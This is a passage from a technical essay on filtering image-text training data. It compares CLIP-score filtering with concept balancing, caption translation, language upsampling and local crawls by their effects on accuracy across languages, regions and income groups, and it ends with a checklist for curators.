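The best argument for CLIP filtering is that it reduces the training a model needs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the CLIP-filtered model had a better COCO score after 5 billion examples (64.0%) than the random English model had after 30 billion (63.0%). It also needed about half as much training to reach 73% on ImageNet. A university group with only enough compute for a short training run would lose a lot of performance by not filtering.

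However, the advantage can shrink with longer training. On ImageNet, the CLIP-filtered model led by 3.5 points after 1 billion examples and by 0.4 after 30 billion. A large company that trains for much longer has less to gain from filtering.

Good curation also saves money on newer models. *20/20 Vision Language Models* compares its small models with others that used up to about 150 times as much compute, and reports that curation closes the gap in quality relative to cost. But filtering doesn't always help. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a large open dataset for training such models, rates the data on four kinds of quality and finds that removing low-scoring examples generally doesn't improve the average benchmark score.

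The English filter's average losses were small, at 1.4 points on Dollar Street and 1.0 on GeoDE, and a company whose customers mostly write in English might reasonably prefer the 5 points it gained on COCO. But the filter also widened the income gap on Dollar Street by 5.1 points, so users in poor households lose more than the average suggests.

A model can also match English-only training on ImageNet without discarding data from the rest of the world. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated global data for five-sixths of its training and on English pairs for the last sixth. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, the same as the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher than those models. Mixing the two kinds of data in equal parts from the start gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks.

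They also write that models trained first on English data still lag on cultural tests after further training on global data. Their landmark results don't fully support this. A model that switched to global data for the last third of its training reached 49.2%, almost the same as a model trained on global data throughout. The damage to landmark recognition is therefore largely reversible if someone has kept the rejected pairs.

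Both teams removed harmful images and personal information from all their training sets, including the ones they call unfiltered, so their results are not an argument against safety filters.

Wider coverage doesn't help every kind of model either. *Pretrain Where?* (2026) compares satellite-image models that share a design and training procedure but were trained on data from either one continent or the whole world. The model trained only on European data did best, including on tasks outside Europe. The amount of variation across wavelengths within each image mattered more than geographic coverage. Satellite images have no captions or local names, so this may not apply to vision-language models, but it is a good reason to test the effect of geographic coverage instead of assuming it.

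### Whether the gap persists in current models

The gap between income groups was still there in 2026. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how image models will perform on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Better models were more accurate for all income groups, but the improvement was larger for richer homes. One version of SigLIP 2 recognized 55.2% of Dollar Street objects, up from 52.1% for its predecessor, but its developers found that the differences between income groups shrank little or not at all, despite the model's multilingual training data.

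Large multimodal models also do better on some countries than others. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether they can pick which of two pictures matches a country's values. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 70.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini 66.6%. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 68.8% for the United States and 68.3% for Germany, but 58.9% for India and 58.1% for Mexico. This task is harder and more subjective than naming a stove, and some countries' questions may be harder than others.

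Model performance can differ with a region's income even without pictures. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of questions about places, eight of nine models given the relevant background text scored higher on high-income regions, by up to 5.8 points. That text was typically 1.4 times as long for high-income regions, which could explain some of the difference.

These 2026 tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering. Measuring that would require training current designs on matched datasets. Wang and colleagues came closest when they connected their image encoders to a language model and trained the combination on a range of tasks. Encoders trained on 100 billion pairs had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1 billion. However, most of the tasks involved reading documents, counting objects, answering questions about everyday scenes and the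 like, so they are unlikely to reveal whether a model has learned more about Telugu festivals or Kenyan kitchens.

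## Curation rules that keep more of the world

Curators who need filtering to reduce training compute can replace the rule that discards image-text pairs with low CLIP scores. They can balance the concepts that captions mention, translate captions before scoring them, repeat pairs in rare languages, or collect pages in one language from the start.

### Matching captions to a list of concepts

MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to rebuild CLIP's training data, selects pairs by their text alone and doesn't score them with a model. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe its three steps:

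1. List about 500,000 English concepts, taken from WordNet entries, Wikipedia article titles, and words and two-word phrases in Wikipedia's text.
2. Search each caption for these entries, and drop the pair if there are none.
3. Count how many captions contain each entry. Keep every pair with a rare entry and a random selection of the rest.

An entry is rare if fewer than t captions contain it. For a common entry, the chance of keeping a pair is t divided by the number of captions that contain the entry. MetaCLIP's largest dataset used t = 170,000. If 1.7 million captions contain "dog", a pair whose caption matches no other entry has a 10% chance of being kept. If 340,000 contain "lawn", the chance is 50%. A pair whose caption contains both words can be kept through either one, so its chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If the caption also contains a rare entry, perhaps "street organ", the pair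 is always kept. More than 170,000 pictures of dogs can remain because many of their captions also match other entries.

Meta (2025) reports that this rule reduced about 10.7 billion pairs to 2.5 billion. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024), the original MetaCLIP paper, compared datasets of about 400 million pairs, using the same amount of training for each. MetaCLIP's selection gave higher ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's or LAION's data, and balancing mattered as much as matching.

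The rule is also easy to audit because a curator can look up which entries a caption matched and its chance of being kept under each one, which is impossible with a CLIP score. But the rule doesn't compare the caption with the picture, so a company logo captioned "dog" is as likely to be kept as a photograph of a dog with the same caption.

### A separate threshold for each language

MetaCLIP discarded every caption that wasn't in English, which made up more than half of its pool. MetaCLIP 2 keeps them, using concept lists with over 27 million entries in more than 300 languages. Software identifies each caption's language, then searches the caption for entries from that language's list. The lists have to be separate because "MIT" is a university in English and "mit" means "with" in German.

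The threshold also has to differ between languages. Suppose a large language has 1,000 captions and a small one has 100, with the same mix of subjects. Each caption matches one concept. The table shows how many pairs would remain on average.

| Concept | Large language, all pairs | Kept at t = 100 | Small language, all pairs | Kept at t = 100 | Kept at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 600 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
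| House | 340 | 100 | 34 | 34 | 10 |
| Street organ | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Share showing street organs | 6% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 23% |

If the small language uses the large language's threshold, all its concepts count as rare, so nothing is removed and dogs and houses still dominate. MetaCLIP 2 therefore chooses each language's threshold so that rare entries account for 6% of all matches, the same share as in the English data. In the example, a threshold of 10 does this.

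However, separate thresholds remove 74 of the small language's 100 pairs, and the evidence that its speakers benefit is weak. When Chuang and colleagues tested a small model, switching from a shared threshold to separate ones raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%. Accuracy on Babel-ImageNet, which translates ImageNet's categories into 280 languages, stayed at 31.5%, and scores on XM3600 and CVQA rose by at most 1.3 points. English gained most, probably because the lower thresholds removed many common pairs in other languages and left English a larger share of a fixed amount of training.

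#### English and multilingual results

The main experiments used two larger model designs, ViT-L/14 and the bigger ViT-H/14. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Data | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | XM3600, finding the caption | CVQA, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5 | – | – | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
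| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4 | – | – | – |
| ViT-H/14 | Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 47.1 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 50.2 | 64.3 | 57.4 |

English makes up 44% of the worldwide data, so a model has to train on 2.3 times as many pairs to see the same amount of English. With that extra training, the larger model improved on ImageNet, while the smaller one got slightly worse. Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data help each other once the model is big enough.

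The multilingual half of that claim has good support, since training on the full dataset beat training on only its non-English part on all three multilingual tests. The English half is less certain because the comparison lacks an English-only model trained on 29 billion pairs, and some of the gain may come from the longer training. When the English-only and worldwide models each trained on 13 billion pairs, the worldwide model scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet, so a developer with a fixed budget should expect a similar small loss.

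In return, worldwide data raised the larger model's landmark accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8% with equal training. Accuracy on the household objects in Dollar Street stayed at 37.2%, and the longer training raised it only to 37.9%. Landmarks suit a concept list because many have their own Wikipedia articles. Household objects have common names, and a picture captioned only "stove" is equally likely to be kept whether it shows a gas cooker or an open hearth.

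Sources disagree on the size of even this well-documented dataset. Meta's project page lists 2.5 billion pairs, while the conference slides by Chuang and colleagues list 5 billion, about 2 billion of them English. The larger figure fits better with the paper, which describes the English part alone as comparable in size to MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion pairs.

### Translating captions before scoring them

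Curators can keep a CLIP-type filter and reduce its preference for English by translating the captions first. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated all 128 million captions in DataComp's second-smallest pool into English. They then rescored every image-caption pair with a filter that Fang and colleagues had trained on public data, and kept the top 20%.

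The whole pool needs filtering again after translation because the filter scores each image together with its caption. An image that scored poorly with its Turkish caption may score well with an English one, but it stays excluded if only the pairs that already passed are translated. Rescoring replaced about a third of the selected images.

| Pairs in the top 20% | Before translation | After translation |
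|---|---|---|
| English originals | 14.9 million | 11.0 million |
| Other languages | 10.7 million | 14.6 million |

The pool had about 40 million English captions and 88 million in other languages. Before translation, the pass rates were therefore about 37% for English and 12% for other languages, which made English captions three times as likely to pass. After translation, the rates were 28% and 17%, and English captions were still 1.7 times as likely to pass.

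Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on the different selections. The last column gives accuracy for whichever GeoDE region the model did worst on.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Chosen by original caption | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 35.0% | 68.8% |
| Same images, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 33.1% | 66.8% |
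| Translated first, then chosen | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 35.9% | 70.9% |
| Both selections, original and translated captions | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 36.1% | 72.5% |

Translating the captions without filtering again made the model worse on every measure in the table, so the gain comes from the different pairs that the filter selects after translation. In a comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs, translating before filtering improved accuracy in every GeoDE region, with the largest gain, 5.5 points, in Africa. The gain in Africa is hard to explain by language alone, because few of the added captions were in African languages.

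The images themselves also differ. A simple classifier distinguished pictures with English captions from those with non-English captions 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was not given the captions, although logos and printed words in some pictures would have helped it.

Machine translation can make serious errors on alt-text, which is often a string of product terms. The software misidentified a Romanian advertisement for a white and oak double bed as Catalan and translated part of it as "Bedroom floor" and "married". Nguyen and colleagues estimated translation quality by translating captions into English and back, then measuring how similar the result was to the original, where a score of 1 means the same. Bengali scored 0.88, but Marathi scored 0.27, Irish 0.24 and Chechen 0.06. Some low scores may reflect weaknesses in the model that measured similarity. Still, a curator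 should check the translations from each language before relying on them, because a caption that turns into nonsense will probably fail the filter.

The other drawback is that a model trained only on translations learns no other language. Keeping both the original and translated captions reduces this problem. With ten times as much training, the combined set also performed best, scoring 43.5% on the 38 tests, compared with 41.4% for either version alone.

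Machine-written captions were a poor replacement in the same study, though they could avoid the need for translation. When a captioning model described the selected images from scratch, the trained model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, although it got better at matching pictures with texts. The original captions apparently contained useful information that the captioning model couldn't supply, such as the names of local things.

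### Repeating pairs in rare languages

Wang and colleagues tried to improve results for seven rare languages in WebLI-100B by upsampling them, or showing their image-text pairs to the model more often. Together these languages made up 0.8% of the data. In the new mix, each made up 1%, and the original data filled the other 93%.

The table shows how often a model found the right image for a caption in XM3600, after training on 100 billion examples.

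| Language | Original share | Increase | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.267% | 4 times | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 4 times | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 9 times | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 9 times | 16.3% | 25.1% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 22 times | 10.4% | 21.8% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 28 times | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| Maori | 0.001% | 1,000 times | 0.4% | 3.8% |

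Average accuracy in matching captions to images and images to captions rose from 25.0% to 29.9% for the seven languages. For the other languages tested it fell only from 54.6% to 54.3%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.3 points. When the model trained on a dataset of just 1 billion pairs, the seven languages gained more, 8.9 points, and the others lost 0.7, so the method may suit curators with less data.

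Repetition doesn't add new pictures, however. WebLI-100B has about a million Maori image-text pairs, and the model trained on each one around a thousand times but still failed on 96% of Maori captions. At that point, the remedy is to collect more data.

The method also depends on software that can identify the language. Wang and colleagues couldn't upsample Cusco Quechua, one of the languages in XM3600, because their language detector didn't support it. The model found the right Quechua caption about 6% of the time before the change and 7% after.

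### Starting from local web pages

Curators can build a new dataset for a single language from web pages in that language. *WAON* does this for Japanese, using six Common Crawl snapshots from 2024 and 2025. It kept only pages whose declared language was Japanese and that passed a language check, then extracted images with alt-text or a visible caption, which recovers captioned photographs that most large datasets miss.

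They then removed duplicates, small images and explicit material, and scored the remaining pairs with SigLIP 2. They looked at 100 pairs across the range of scores and set the threshold at 0.1, which left 155 million pairs.

To test the data, the researchers gave a SigLIP 2 model the same amount of further training on each of three Japanese datasets. WAON-Bench is their test of 374 Japanese subjects, from Shiba Inu dogs to Tokyo Tower. The version of ImageNet used here has Japanese category names.

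| Further training | Pairs available | WAON-Bench | ImageNet | XM3600, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| WAON | 155 million | 95.1% | 49.6% | 73.5% |
| Re-LAION's Japanese captions | 85 million | 93.0% | 47.4% | 72.4% |
| Re-LAION's English captions, translated | 1.45 billion | 76.8% | 51.7% | 73.8% |

Translating English captions into Japanese made the model fluent but worse at recognizing Japanese subjects. This doesn't contradict the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who translated captions into English, which added pictures from abroad.

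A curator may be able to get most of this benefit without a new crawl. In the team's comparison of equal-sized sets, Re-LAION's Japanese captions did about as well as WAON. Extracting one language from an existing dataset is much less work than crawling, although 29% of the links in that Japanese subset were already dead by June 2025.

A local crawl also needs a large local web. WebLI-100B has about 190 times as many Japanese pages as Swahili ones, so the same procedure might produce only about 800,000 Swahili pairs. WAON still relies on SigLIP 2 for filtering, and the effect is unknown because WAON doesn't measure what each step removed. If SigLIP 2 gives low scores to some kinds of Japanese pictures, those pictures are missing from WAON too.

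### Gaps in the concept lists

Replacing a CLIP filter with a concept list changes what the dataset leaves out. MetaCLIP 2 (Chuang et al.) builds its lists from Wikipedia in 329 languages and from WordNet in only 31. A language with a small Wikipedia gets a list based on little text, and one with no Wikipedia or WordNet gets none. MetaCLIP 2 also ranks article titles by how often people read them, which favors subjects that are already popular.

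The method protects rare things only if they are on the list, though a missing entry doesn't always remove a picture. Suppose a caption describes a street during a local festival that isn't listed. The caption still matches "street", so the picture isn't dropped at once. But a picture matched only by a very common word has a low chance of being kept, perhaps one in ten, whereas this one would have been kept for certain if the festival had been listed.

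Curators can check for this problem by counting the captions in each language that match nothing and asking speakers of that language to read a sample. The speakers can then add the missing names, which is simpler than retraining a filter model.

### More languages and more culture

Adding languages may also bring less cultural variety than a curator expects. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts by cultural content and by the places they describe. As they added languages to each dataset, the number of places described kept rising, but the share of texts with cultural content levelled off.

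All the tagged datasets contain only text for training language models, so the result may not hold for image-text pairs. A photograph can show local clothing or buildings even if its caption mentions neither. The tags are also less reliable for culture than for place, so the finding about places is better supported. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the majority of human reviewers ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across languages for culture, and from 0.49 to 1.00 for whether a text mentions a place.

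The share of texts with cultural content seemed to depend more on how people collected the data than on how many languages it covered. Cultural content appeared in 68% of the prompts in a set written by volunteers around the world and about 65% of the texts in a large multilingual web crawl. It appeared in 12% of the instructions in a chatbot training set and under 1% of the problems in a reasoning set.

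Texts in one language can also be mostly about one country. In the web crawl, 74% of the Portuguese cultural texts that named a place were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal, while no Portuguese-speaking African country was in the top five. A curator therefore can't reliably get pictures from Angola or Mozambique by raising the share of Portuguese.

Sahu and colleagues also found that labeling cultural content can work better than selecting it. Further training on only the culturally tagged part of a dataset barely changed a model's score on a test of social norms and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Adding the tags to the full dataset raised the norms score by 8 points without affecting mathematics. They did not test images, but curators could try the same approach with country or language labels.

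### Inclusion without consent

A dataset that covers more of the world also uses more people's photographs and words without asking them. A family in a small town may be glad that a filter dropped their pictures. Better recognition of local objects may help people there, but it may also help companies sell products or authorities identify where someone took a photograph, and the people in the pictures have no say in how it is used.

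The usual safeguards don't amount to consent. *WAON* releases links instead of images, leaves users responsible for following each website's terms, and promises a way to report pairs for removal. But people can request removal only after discovering that they are in the dataset, and by then others may have trained models on their pictures. Chuang and colleagues use a face detector to remove biometric data, which protects privacy but doesn't let photographers or writers choose whether their work is included.

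This objection applies equally to the English pairs that existing filters keep, so it isn't a defense of those filters. But it is a stronger objection to some of the alternatives. Upsampling shows the model each Maori picture about a thousand times, which makes the model more likely to memorize it. For small communities, paying people to contribute pictures, as GeoDE did, is a better way to fill a gap. It costs more per image, but the contributors know what they are agreeing to, and they can photograph things that no web page shows.

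### A checklist for curators

Whichever rule a curator chooses, these four steps make its effects visible to others.

1. Log removals by stage. Record how many pairs entered and left each step, in the order the steps ran, with the exact rule and software version. Count failed downloads and captions that matched no concept separately from pairs that a filter rejected.

2. Publish pass rates for each language, country domain and website category, along with the number of pairs behind each rate. Give separate figures for English captions, so that readers can tell a preference for a language from a preference for a place. Imputed attributes such as gender need a note on how the software assigned them and how often it was wrong.

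3. Retain a random sample of rejected pairs from every stage, with their links, texts, scores and image fingerprints. Sample rare languages more heavily and record the sampling rates. With 400 pairs from a language's candidate pool, a measured pass rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Finding 400 Telugu pairs in a purely random sample of WebLI-100B would take a sample of about 1.1 million. Leave illegal material out of the sample, and delete pairs from it when people ask.

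4. Test on more than one region and more than one kind of subject. Train the same model with and without the rule, and report accuracy for each region and income group, not just the average. Include household objects as well as landmarks, because a rule can improve one without the other, as MetaCLIP 2's did.
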